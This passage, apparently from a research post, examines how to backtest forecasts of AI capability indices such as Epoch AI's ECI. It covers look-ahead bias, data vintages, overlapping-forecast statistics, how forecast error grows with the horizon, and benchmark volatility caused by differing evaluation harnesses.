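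Even a strict rule can go wrong if the forecaster applies it to today's list of benchmarks, because tests that researchers abandoned have few recent results and may be missing from the list. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes the same bias in forecasting questions written after the event. Once a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so question writers who work from the news rarely ask about its later revenue.

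Asking a language model to choose the core set "as of 2024" is no safer. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October, but a stated cutoff clearly doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later, so a model's release date is a safer limit.

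The last source of false accuracy is the index itself, because later scores can change the estimates of earlier gains. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 5% to 10% in the year before the forecast origin. Based on the few scores available at the time, the benchmark's estimated slope might be 0.10, which implies a gain of 7.5 points on the index. After stronger models have taken the benchmark, the estimated slope might be 0.21, and the same rise implies a gain of 3.6 points. A forecasting test based on the later fit therefore uses a better measurement of the past than anyone had at the time.

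The remedy is to use the data as it stood at the forecast origin. If no copy survives, the forecaster can delete every score published after the origin and refit the index. The cutoff applies to the score's publication date rather than the model's release date, because researchers often run old models on new benchmarks. This does not undo later corrections to the remaining scores. Investors who test trading strategies on old company accounts have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures.

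### A full test, step by step

The following procedure avoids all four errors.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the horizon h, the scale for measuring gains, the range of forecast origins and the rule for choosing the core set.
2. Take the first origin, t. Fit the headline index to the data vintage from that date.
3. Apply the rule to choose the core set. Calculate the core gain K(t) and the headline gain G(t) over the past year.
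4. Forecast the headline gain from t to t + h in three ways: by assuming no change in the rate of gain, by extending a straight line through the past headline record, and by using the gap regression. Estimate the regression only from earlier origins whose outcomes a forecaster would have known at t.
5. Calculate the actual gain from the vintage of t + h, taking both ends of the period from the same fit.
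6. Square the error of each forecast.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a headline measure that leaves out the core benchmarks.
8. Move the origin forward by a month and return to step 2. After the last origin, compare the average squared errors.

At first, the forecaster has to fix the coefficients of the gap regression in step 4 in advance, for example at a = 0 and b = 1, because estimating them requires several forecast outcomes. The ECI's frontier record begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first monthly origin with a full year of data behind it is April 2024, and the outcome of a 12-month forecast made then arrives in April 2025.

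The published ECI record gives a rough baseline for a core set to beat. The straight line in the table is the average pace since GPT-4. The values come from later fits, which breaks the rule in step 2, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Origin | Actual gain over the next year | No change in the rate of gain | Squared error | Average pace since GPT-4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
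| November 2024 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 64 |
| November 2025 | 24 | 14 | 100 | 9 | 225 |

The no-change forecast has a root mean square error of 7.6 points, compared with 12.0 for the average-pace forecast. To beat the no-change forecast in both years, a core forecast had to lie between 10 and 18 points in 2024 and between 14 and 34 in 2025. Any core set that had been rising somewhat faster than the headline measure would have met both conditions with b = 1, because the headline measure sped up twice in a row. The same forecast would have been less accurate than the no-change forecast if progress had slowed.

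### How much twenty forecasts are worth

Making one forecast each month from April 2024 to November 2025 gives 20 forecasts of the gain over the following 12 months. Consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so these are not 20 independent tests. The record since GPT-4 contains only three complete, non-overlapping years, and a forecast based on the past year's gain needs the first as input, which leaves two to test it on.

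Economists usually compare two sets of forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. For each origin, it takes the difference between the squared errors,

d(t) = (error of the headline forecast)² − (error of the core forecast)²,

which is positive when the core forecast is more accurate. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V / T),

where d̄ is the average difference, T is the number of forecasts and V is a variance that allows for the overlap. For 12-month forecasts made every month,

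V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₁₁).

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k months apart. The sum stops at 11 because windows that start 12 months apart don't overlap.

If the correlation between two differences equals the share of months that their windows have in common, 20 monthly differences contain about as much information as two independent ones. A test that ignores this overlap then produces a statistic about three times too large. A statistic of 3.0, which seems significant, should be about 1.0, which is well within the range of chance.

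Including the covariances is the right approach, but 20 forecasts are too few to estimate them. Only nine pairs of forecasts are 11 months apart, so γ₁₁ is mostly noise. The estimate of V can even come out negative, in which case the statistic doesn't exist. A standard small-sample correction, due to Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T].

With T = 20 and h = 12, this is 0.42. The uncorrected statistic would have to exceed about 4.9, instead of the usual value of about 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

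Counting wins leads to the same conclusion. Even if the core forecast won in each of three separate years, a fair coin would do as well one time in eight. Bringing that chance below 5% would require a win in each of five separate years.

The forecasts also depend on the same few events. Everyone who made a 12-month forecast in the summer of 2024 was in effect betting on whether something like reasoning models would appear. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one winner of an even presidential race and bases every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time, one lucky guess gives this forecaster an excellent record on many questions. A core set that did well throughout 2024 and 2025 could likewise have done so only because reasoning models arrived.

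### Tests on a random sample of models

No published AI study follows the full procedure, but several follow parts of it. The table shows which models they set aside for testing and what they used to predict the results.

| Test | Models set aside | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, time horizons | A random 40% | The models' own index scores |
| Ruan and colleagues, main tests | Stronger models | The models' own scores on other benchmarks |
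| Ruan and colleagues, follow-up | Newer models | The models' own scores on other benchmarks |
| *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, main backtest | Later frontier models | Release date or training compute |
| Ho and colleagues, September 2024 | Frontier models of the following year | The past trend |

The first three tests need benchmark scores for the very models they predict, which a forecaster doesn't have.

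Ho and colleagues' R² of 0.85 for METR's time horizons is the best-known result of this kind. They fitted the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58),

where C is a model's capability on the raw scale and the horizon is in minutes. The formula gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. It is sensitive to small errors, since raising C by 0.1, or roughly 2.4 ECI points, lengthens the predicted horizon by 45%.

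METR's time horizon is not an input to the index, so the result doesn't come from direct overlap. However, the test compares levels, and newer models tend to have both higher capabilities and longer horizons. The baselines were single benchmarks, not release date, so it is unclear how close a simple time trend would have come to the 0.85.

Splitting the models at random also makes the task easier, because most of the test models then have close relatives in the training data. Some of those relatives are newer than the test model, whereas a forecaster has only older ones. Ye and colleagues describe a similar problem in their study of BIG-bench, where a model's result on a task with two worked examples in the prompt is easy to guess if the training data contain its results with one and three.

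The results for single benchmarks show how selection can mislead. Ho and colleagues left 20 of the 38 benchmarks out of this comparison because they had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Among the other 18, GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75 and FrontierMath 0.97, compared with the median of 0.62. LiveBench, a broad test with regularly updated questions, and SWE-bench Verified both had an R² below zero.

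FrontierMath's result is a weak reason to build a core set around it, because it comes from about ten models, of which only about four would be in the test set. The six benchmarks that beat the full index each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. Ho and colleagues warn that very high values are easier to get with so few data points. The comparison suggests that one benchmark is usually a poor substitute for the index, but it provides little evidence about a core set because they didn't try sets of five or ten.

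### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues set a harder task by fitting their formulas to weak models and testing them on strong ones. They collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families and reduced them to three principal components, which accounted for about 97% of the variance. The first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They then predicted a model's score on a new task with

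score = 1 − h + hσ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three components. The lowest possible score is 1 − h, which allows for a floor above zero, though h came out as 1 in most of the experiments. In most of the tests, they fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on the 30 that used more.

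Models had seemed to improve suddenly on some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words. Scores on a volatile benchmark similarly stay flat and then jump. Scores on the standard benchmarks predicted many of these jumps quite accurately, even when almost all the models used to fit the predictions scored only slightly above chance on the task. When Ruan and colleagues varied which models they set aside for testing, predictions from benchmark scores had a lower overall error than predictions from training compute in seven of eight comparisons. The benchmark-based predictions were less accurate for transcribing speech sounds, a skill that the standard benchmarks may not cover.

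This is the best evidence that ordinary benchmarks contain information about jumps elsewhere, though only for models that already exist.

The tests on AI agents are weaker than they look. Ruan and colleagues set aside the top 10% of models for testing, which meant only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on another. The predictions for these models were close, but predictions were somewhat too low when a fifth of the models were set aside instead. Ruan and colleagues also chose three components partly because that number predicted best in most of the experiments, so the choice wasn't independent of the results.

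Their follow-up guards against this kind of selection. In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas and promised to check them on newer models four months later. One formula predicts performance on GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning. It gives the log-odds of a correct answer as

1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC-C + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 WinoGrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97,

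with every score between 0 and 1. For the largest Llama 2 model, the sum is −1.58, which corresponds to a predicted score of 17%.

The formula is in effect a weighted core set of seven benchmarks, and nobody could adjust the weights after seeing the results. By September, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model in the training data. They judged most predictions reasonable and better than predictions based on training compute, although the formula for GSM8K without reasoning was "a bit off". The test covered four months, which is shorter than the medium term, and the predictions again required the new models' scores on the other benchmarks.

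### Predicting later models from the date

Before benchmark scores became common predictors, researchers mostly extrapolated from training compute. David Owen did this for BIG-bench in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports that he could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues add that forecasting was especially hard before scores reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Both points count against a very small core set, because less of the noise averages out with fewer benchmarks and one test that is still near zero can distort the whole set.

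Pimpale and colleagues ran the most careful time-ordered test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the older groups. The methods predicted scores on six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

In a preliminary test, the researchers predicted new models' scores on a target benchmark from information they assumed they already had about those models. The most accurate predictor was the first principal component of the models' scores on the other benchmarks, with a root mean square error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points with Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date. The researchers avoided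 two of the mistakes described above by leaving the target benchmark out of the principal component and fitting it only to data available at the time. The larger error with release date also means that the benchmarks' success doesn't come from the passage of time alone.

In the main test, the methods predicted frontier performance from release date or training compute. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted the models' Elo rating or principal component and then converted it into a score. The table gives root mean square errors in percentage points.

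| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date had about a third less error when they used the principal component as an intermediate step. This suggests that other benchmarks contain useful information about a single benchmark's future scores. But a subset might not improve a forecast of the whole index, which already averages over many benchmarks.

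The numbers are also uncertain because each group contained only a few frontier models and some test periods were as short as two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. They forecast performance levels rather than gains, and didn't compare their forecasts with a forecast of no change, which can be hard to beat over two months.

Ho and colleagues' straight-line forecast from September 2024 is an example of the headline-trend forecast in step 4, and it proved slightly too low. It covers a longer period, up to a year, but was made from only one date. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made the forecast too low by a larger margin. A forecaster who chose the data's starting year afterwards could therefore make the same method look better or worse.

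They describe extending the record rather than refitting the index to the September 2024 data, so the estimated capabilities probably reflect some later scores. A core set of benchmarks might not have produced a better forecast. Every model that raised the frontier after the start of October was a reasoning model, and none was publicly available at the beginning of September, so no selection of benchmarks could have included their results. A forecast from a core set could have been higher only if scores on the chosen benchmarks were already rising faster for some other reason.

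### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also predicted benchmark scores for January 2026, so they could not have known the outcomes. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method had come second in their backtest, but they chose it because Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading models.

The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with a simple agent limited to 50 messages and two million tokens per problem, and 87% with the best publicly known setups. The difference was already large at the time of the forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

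Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The higher forecast was about six points above that, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. A forecast of no change from 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low.

The benchmark itself may explain part of the shortfall. The forecast assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, and it predicted that scores would reach 90% around March 2026. The faulty tests that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark in February 2026 may have kept scores lower. Developers' published scores usually come from more elaborate setups, so checking the 54% forecast would require running the original simple agent with the models of January 2026.

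For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts. Their central estimate for reaching 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any plausible date would fall within that interval, so an outcome inside it would be very weak evidence for the method.

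## How forecast error grows with the horizon

A forecast two years ahead will usually miss by more than one six months ahead. How much more depends on the source of the error. Unpredictable events accumulate after the forecast is made, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the pace of progress from the start.

### Shocks and a misjudged pace

Suppose that the frontier record y rises by μ points a year on average, and that each year also brings an independent random shock with variance σ². After h years the record is

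y(t + h) = y(t) + μh + (the shocks of the next h years).

The forecaster doesn't know μ and uses m, the average yearly gain over the past T years. The forecast is y(t) + mh, so the error is

(μ − m)h + (the shocks of the next h years).

The future shocks have a variance of σ²h. The estimate m differs from μ by the average of T past shocks, which has a variance of σ²/T, and multiplying that difference by h turns the variance into σ²h²/T. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up:

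expected squared error = σ²h + σ²h²/T.

For a pace estimated over two years (T = 2), the formula gives the following values. The typical error is the square root of the total.

| Horizon | Future shocks | Misjudged pace | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5σ² | 0.125σ² | 0.625σ² | 0.79σ |
| 1 year | σ² | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² | 1.22σ |
| 2 years | 2σ² | 2σ² | 4σ² | 2σ |

The typical forecast error at two years is about two and a half times the error at six months. Misjudging the pace of capability gains accounts for a fifth of the squared error at six months and half of it at two years.

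Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They projected the average pace of the previous five years forward from every possible date in each record, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. The squared errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would imply. A version with positively correlated shocks, in which an unusually fast year tends to be followed by another, fitted much better. With the best-fitting correlation and five years of data, that version raises the expected squared error by 40% at two years and barely changes it at one year.

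The formula needs a value for σ, and the ECI record is too short to estimate it reliably. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the frontier's half-year gains since September 2023 are 0.3, 3.5, 12.7, 7.3, 6.2 and 6.3 points. All six gains give a σ of about 5.8 points and typical errors of 4.6, 7.1 and 11.7 points at the three horizons in the table. The last three alone give a σ of 0.9 points and errors of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.8 points. The larger errors are more realistic if a jump like the one in late 2024 can happen again, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 suggests that it can.

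The formula also assumes that shocks last. Epoch AI's published forecast assumes instead that records scatter around a fixed line, and that one model's distance above the line does little to predict where the next will land. Its 90% prediction interval therefore widens slowly, from 8.0 points in June 2026, where the fitted data end, to 10.1 points in January 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above the line. If the line holds, the record will be about 182 a year later, but if the six-point gain lasts and progress continues at 14 points a year, it will be 188. Farmer and Lafond found that treating shocks as lasting gave better forecasts of technology costs on average, especially at short horizons.

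### Why six months is also hard

Errors are smaller over six months, but so is the gain, which is only seven points at the recent pace. That gain comes in a few jumps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set new records. After the first, new records came every 53 days and added 2.2 points on average, but individual gains ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.0 for o1.

If launches came at random at this rate and each added the average amount, the expected gain over six months would be 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points (54% of the gain). Over two years, the expected gain would be 30 points, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points (27%). These percentages are probably too high because the real launches were more evenly spaced than random ones, but the uncertainty still shrinks relative to the gain as the horizon lengthens.

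The no-change rule, which assumes that next year's gain will equal the past year's, shows how the launches affect real forecasts. The record was 126.2 on 1 September 2023, held by GPT-4, and 130.0 a year later, held by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule adds this 3.8-point gain to 130.0 and predicts 133.8 for 1 September 2025. The actual record on that date was GPT-5's 150.0, so the forecast was 16.2 points too low.

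The table gives the error, actual minus forecast, for four origins. All values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Origin | Gain over the past year | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | 3.8 | +10.8 | +16.2 | +20.5 | +24.9 |
| 1 March 2025 | 16.2 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −4.4 | – |
| 1 September 2025 | 20.0 | −3.8 | −7.5 | – | – |
| 1 March 2026 | 13.6 | −0.5 | – | – | – |

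In every row with more than one error, the errors grow with the horizon, as the formula predicts. But the forecast origin mattered more. The six-month forecast from September 2024 had a larger error than any forecast from the later origins, including the one for 18 months ahead.

Much of that depends on a single launch. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and raised the record by 6.6 points. A forecaster who waited until 13 September would have started from 136.6 and measured a yearly gain of 10.5 points. The forecast for a year later would have been 147.1, with an error of 2.9 points instead of 16.2. The launch has such a large effect because it raises both the starting level and the yearly gain that the rule adds to it.

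The error can also depend on the forecast's exact target date. The 12-month forecast made on 1 March 2025 was 2.6 points too high. Four days after its target date, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record by 2.3 points, and a forecast for that day would have missed by only half a point.

Even the direction of the error can change within weeks. The rule's 12-month forecast from 1 September 2025 was 7.5 points too high, but its forecast from 9 November 2025, one of the two origins tested in the previous section, was about 10 points too low. By November, o1-mini's launch was more than a year old, which lowered the forecast gain from 20 points to 14. Claude Fable 5.2 was then released just before the November forecast's end date, so it counted toward the actual gain.

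A longer window reduces the weight of a single launch. The average pace over the two years to 1 September 2025 was 11.9 points a year, and a 12-month forecast based on it would have missed by only 0.6 points. That was partly luck, since the window combined one very slow year with one very fast one. For the six-month forecast from 1 March 2026, the two-year average was slightly less accurate than the one-year gain, with an error of −1.2 points instead of −0.5.

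None of these forecasts could have been made at the time, because they use revised scores from September 2026 and the index did not yet exist at the first two forecast origins.

### Breaks in the trend

The error formula assumes a constant average pace. If the pace changes, the old estimate is wrong by a fixed amount every year, so the error grows in proportion to the horizon. A forecaster who expects 6 points a year when the frontier has started gaining 14 will be 4 points too low after six months and 16 too low after two years.

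Ho and colleagues looked for such a break by fitting a bent line to the frontier. They estimated the position of the bend from the data, which placed it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 raw units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or very roughly 8 and 17 points a year on the ECI's scale. The pace rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for a detection.

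The April 2024 date is doubtful because it is five months before the first reasoning models came out. A bent line can change slope but cannot jump, so the fit may have put the bend too early in order to reach the higher level of late 2024. Epoch AI's two separate lines allow a jump, but its fit doesn't estimate a date because Epoch AI sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning beforehand. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up during 2024, by a factor of about 1.75. Together, the results support a faster pace from some point in 2024 but don't establish the month.

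Noticing the break in time would have helped little, because most of the error came from what happened after the forecast origin. Between March and September 2024 the record rose by 3.5 points, twice the pace of the full year. A forecaster who projected this faster pace from 1 September would have predicted 137 for a year later, still 13 points too low.

Ho and colleagues tested on artificial data how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated a history in which the pace of capability gains suddenly increased while new benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, generated benchmark scores from it, and gave the method only the scores. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take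 about four times as long on average, whereas it made little difference whether the pace had doubled or increased eightfold.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on artificial histories with no acceleration, and it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of them on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

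Because the method raises so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of an acceleration unless accelerations are common. Suppose that the pace doubles in 10 out of 100 periods and that the method detects all 10. It will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so only 23% of its alarms will be real. If a forecaster doubles the expected pace from 14 to 28 points a year after every alarm, the forecast will usually be too high, by 7 points at six months and 28 points at two years. Under these assumptions, raising the expected pace to only about 17 points a year minimizes the expected squared error.

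Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses the question by comparing forecasts of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a second version of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, including a straight line, a bent line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It checked the predictions against later data, added one more observation, and repeated the process. The forecasts extended up to 12 months, and Epoch AI decided in advance that six months would be the main horizon.

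On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted poorly. Separate lines predicted best overall, and they show a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. This is good evidence of an acceleration, but the test somewhat favors the separate lines. Although each prediction used only earlier observations, nobody in early 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

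WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be due to its unusual setup, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The record also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest break in the trend. A forecaster who wanted steady benchmarks for a core set might have chosen WeirdML, but its trend would not have shown the faster rise in the ECI.

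Several accelerating curves predicted the ECI nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the growth. This matters little at six months and a great deal at two years. Compare a steady 14 points a year with a pace that starts at 14 and increases by 4 points a year every year. The two forecasts differ by

½ × 4 × h²,

which is half a point at six months, 2 points at one year and 8 points at two years. A difference of half a point is far too small to show up in a six-month test, so such a test can't identify the right curve for a two-year forecast. Paleka and colleagues give a similar warning about language models used as forecasters, whose success at short horizons may not carry over to longer ones.

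### Scores that go out of date

A benchmark result can also become less predictive as it ages, even if no new model appears. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, such as patents by year of grant and court cases by year of decision. They used a model's score on questions from one period to predict its score on questions from a later one. The error grew with the gap between the periods, and the largest errors grew most.

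The effect was stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers keep adding to. Thomas and colleagues used the public results of 28 models on 1,055 problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. After they grouped close variants of the same model, scores on problems one month old predicted the next month's scores with an average error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 18.7 points for problems 12 months old. The increase remained when they used the same number of problems from each month, so it didn't come from months with few problems.

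This study tests fixed models on newer questions, so it is not evidence about how far a forecast of frontier capability will miss after 12 months. It does show that a benchmark's scale can change without any announcement when its questions are regularly updated. If a core set includes such a benchmark, the set's measured gain will combine the improvement of the models with the change in the questions.

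The study is also relevant to how much history a forecaster should use. The table gives average errors in percentage points for forecasts of the next month's score. Exponential smoothing averages past scores, giving more weight to recent months.

| Forecast | Dated datasets | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past months | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Last month only | 1.7 | 8.5 |

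The average of all past months did worst in both cases. On the dated datasets, where scores shifted slowly, smoothing beat the last month alone because it removed some of the noise. On LiveCodeBench, the last month alone did slightly better than smoothing because the scores shifted so much that even recent months were out of date.

The same trade-off applies to T, the number of years used to estimate the frontier's pace. A longer window averages out more noise but may include a pace that no longer holds. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window to 16 years, roughly as they would if each technology's pace were constant. The ECI's record covers less than four years and probably already includes one large change of pace.

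### Whether a core set should help most at medium horizons

A core set might be most useful at intermediate horizons, when launch dates no longer determine the result but today's benchmarks still matter. At those horizons, it might give a better estimate of the current pace of progress.

The basic error formula doesn't support this expectation, because a core set can reduce only the part of the error that comes from misjudging the pace, and that part's share grows with the horizon. With T = 2, it makes up 20% of the squared error at six months, 33% at one year and 50% at two years. If the core set removed half of it, the squared error would fall by 10%, 17% and 25% at those horizons. Crone and colleagues' CPI results followed this pattern, with an advantage for core inflation that was still growing at 36 months.

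A peak appears only if the pace itself keeps changing. Suppose that it drifts at random and that its typical change over a year is ω points a year. The expected squared error becomes

σ²h + Ah² + ω²h³/3, where A = σ²/T + ω²T/3.

A is the error in estimating the present pace, which now includes the risk that the past T years are out of date. The last term is the drift still to come. It grows faster than h², a possibility that Farmer and Lafond mention, although they found no strong sign of it in their technologies. The core set can reduce only A, so it can help most where Ah² makes up the largest share of the total, which is at a horizon of

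h = √3 σ/ω.

If ω is zero, there is no peak. The peak falls between 6 and 24 months only if ω is between about 0.9 and 3.5 times σ. The record is much too short to determine whether ω is in that range. A change from 6 to 14 points a year suggests that ω is sizeable, but this is only one observation.

Even if the peak exists, it would be hard to detect. With σ equal to ω and a one-year window, a core set that halved A would reduce the squared error by 19% at six months, 25% at one year, 27% at two years and 23% at four years. The formula also doesn't account for changes in which benchmarks matter. After two years, many of the benchmarks that separate the best models will be ones that were too hard or didn't exist when the forecast was made, and progress on the core set may not predict progress on them well.

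The result that would support a medium-term advantage is a particular pattern in the ratio

R(h) = (squared error of the core forecast) / (squared error of the headline forecast).

The lowest value of R(h) would have to be below 1 and occur between 6 and 24 months, with clearly higher values at both 3 and 36 months. If R(h) kept falling up to 36 months, the basic formula would be the better description. The comparison would have to use the same forecast origins at every horizon, because differences in the mix of origins could create the same pattern. In the table of errors, for example, the only 24-month forecast comes from the worst origin.

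Nobody can run the whole comparison yet, because the first 36-month forecast won't be complete until April 2027. Forecasting once a month from April 2024 gives 26 completed forecasts at six months and 20 at 12 months, but only eight at 24 months, six of them made before o1-mini came out.

Farmer and Lafond's method for handling overlapping forecasts would help to interpret the results. They simulated many artificial histories, ran their forecasting procedure on each, and checked how often chance produced errors like the real ones. A forecaster could likewise simulate histories in which the core set contains no useful information, and check how often R(h) still dips in the medium term. But Farmer and Lafond's conclusions also relied on pooling 53 technologies with separate histories, most of them too short to be informative alone. Pooling the ECI with METR's time horizon and the mathematics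 index would add much less, because all three sped up when the same reasoning models arrived.

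## Whether leaving out volatile benchmarks improves the forecast

Leaving a volatile benchmark out of the core set improves the forecast only if the benchmark adds more noise than information about future changes in the headline measure. Noise here means any part of a gain that doesn't help predict later gains. Because saturation distorts gains in percentage points, volatility is better measured by the variance of a benchmark's gains after they are converted to the capability scale.

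The conversion also exposes benchmarks that only look steady. *A benchmark is a sensor* turns the error in a score into an error in capability by dividing it by the steepness of the benchmark's curve at that score. The post estimates the score error from the differences between models' actual scores and those the ECI formula predicts. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% then implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. If the two errors are independent, a record that climbs from 50% to 95% shows a gain of 14.4 points with an error of

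√(0.75² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 points.

The post assumes that scores scatter equally along the whole curve, but warns that they scatter less near the ends. The noise formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* accounts for this and would give an error of about 1.7 points on the capability scale at a score of 95%, still more than twice the error at 50%. A nearly saturated benchmark is therefore one of the noisiest on the capability scale, even though it seems the steadiest in percentage points.

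### Where the swings come from

Some volatility comes from having few questions. If a model has an even chance on each of 41 problems, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/41), or 7.8 percentage points. At ARC-AGI's slope, that is 1.5 points of capability, compared with 0.3 for a test with 1,000 questions. These figures are upper limits, because on a real test a model almost always solves the easy problems and almost always fails the hard ones, so its score varies less. This kind of noise is the easiest to deal with, since a forecaster can estimate it before seeing any gains.

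Differences in set-up can be much larger. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays interactive games and has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports one model's results on two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

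| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one $26,000, so more spending doesn't explain the difference. Even within the Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 percentage points, and low effort scored worse than none.

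Comparing scores from different harnesses can produce a large false gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from a different harness, Standard. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points came from the change of model and 37.2 from the change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up mattered, attributing the higher scores to retained reasoning and compressed conversations.

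Using only Standard-harness scores would remove this noise just as dropping ARC-AGI-3 would, but it would also keep the 54.9-point gain. The Provider Adapter scores are of little use for measuring gains. At ARC-AGI's slope, the step from 98.6% to 99.9% would count as 13 points of capability, or almost a year of frontier progress, even though both scores come from the same model at different settings.

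Scores on a benchmark can also jump because developers train for it. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, they kept only those from 2024 or later in both groups. From these, they used the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with the most results. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 raw units higher on the reported set, or about three ECI points.

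To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the benchmarks into two random groups. Depending on the anchor benchmark, 10% to 37% of the shuffles (22% on average) gave a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the result isn't statistically significant. The result doesn't rule out targeted training either, because a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a real effect of three points, which is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Publishing a score is also only a rough sign that a developer trained for the test.

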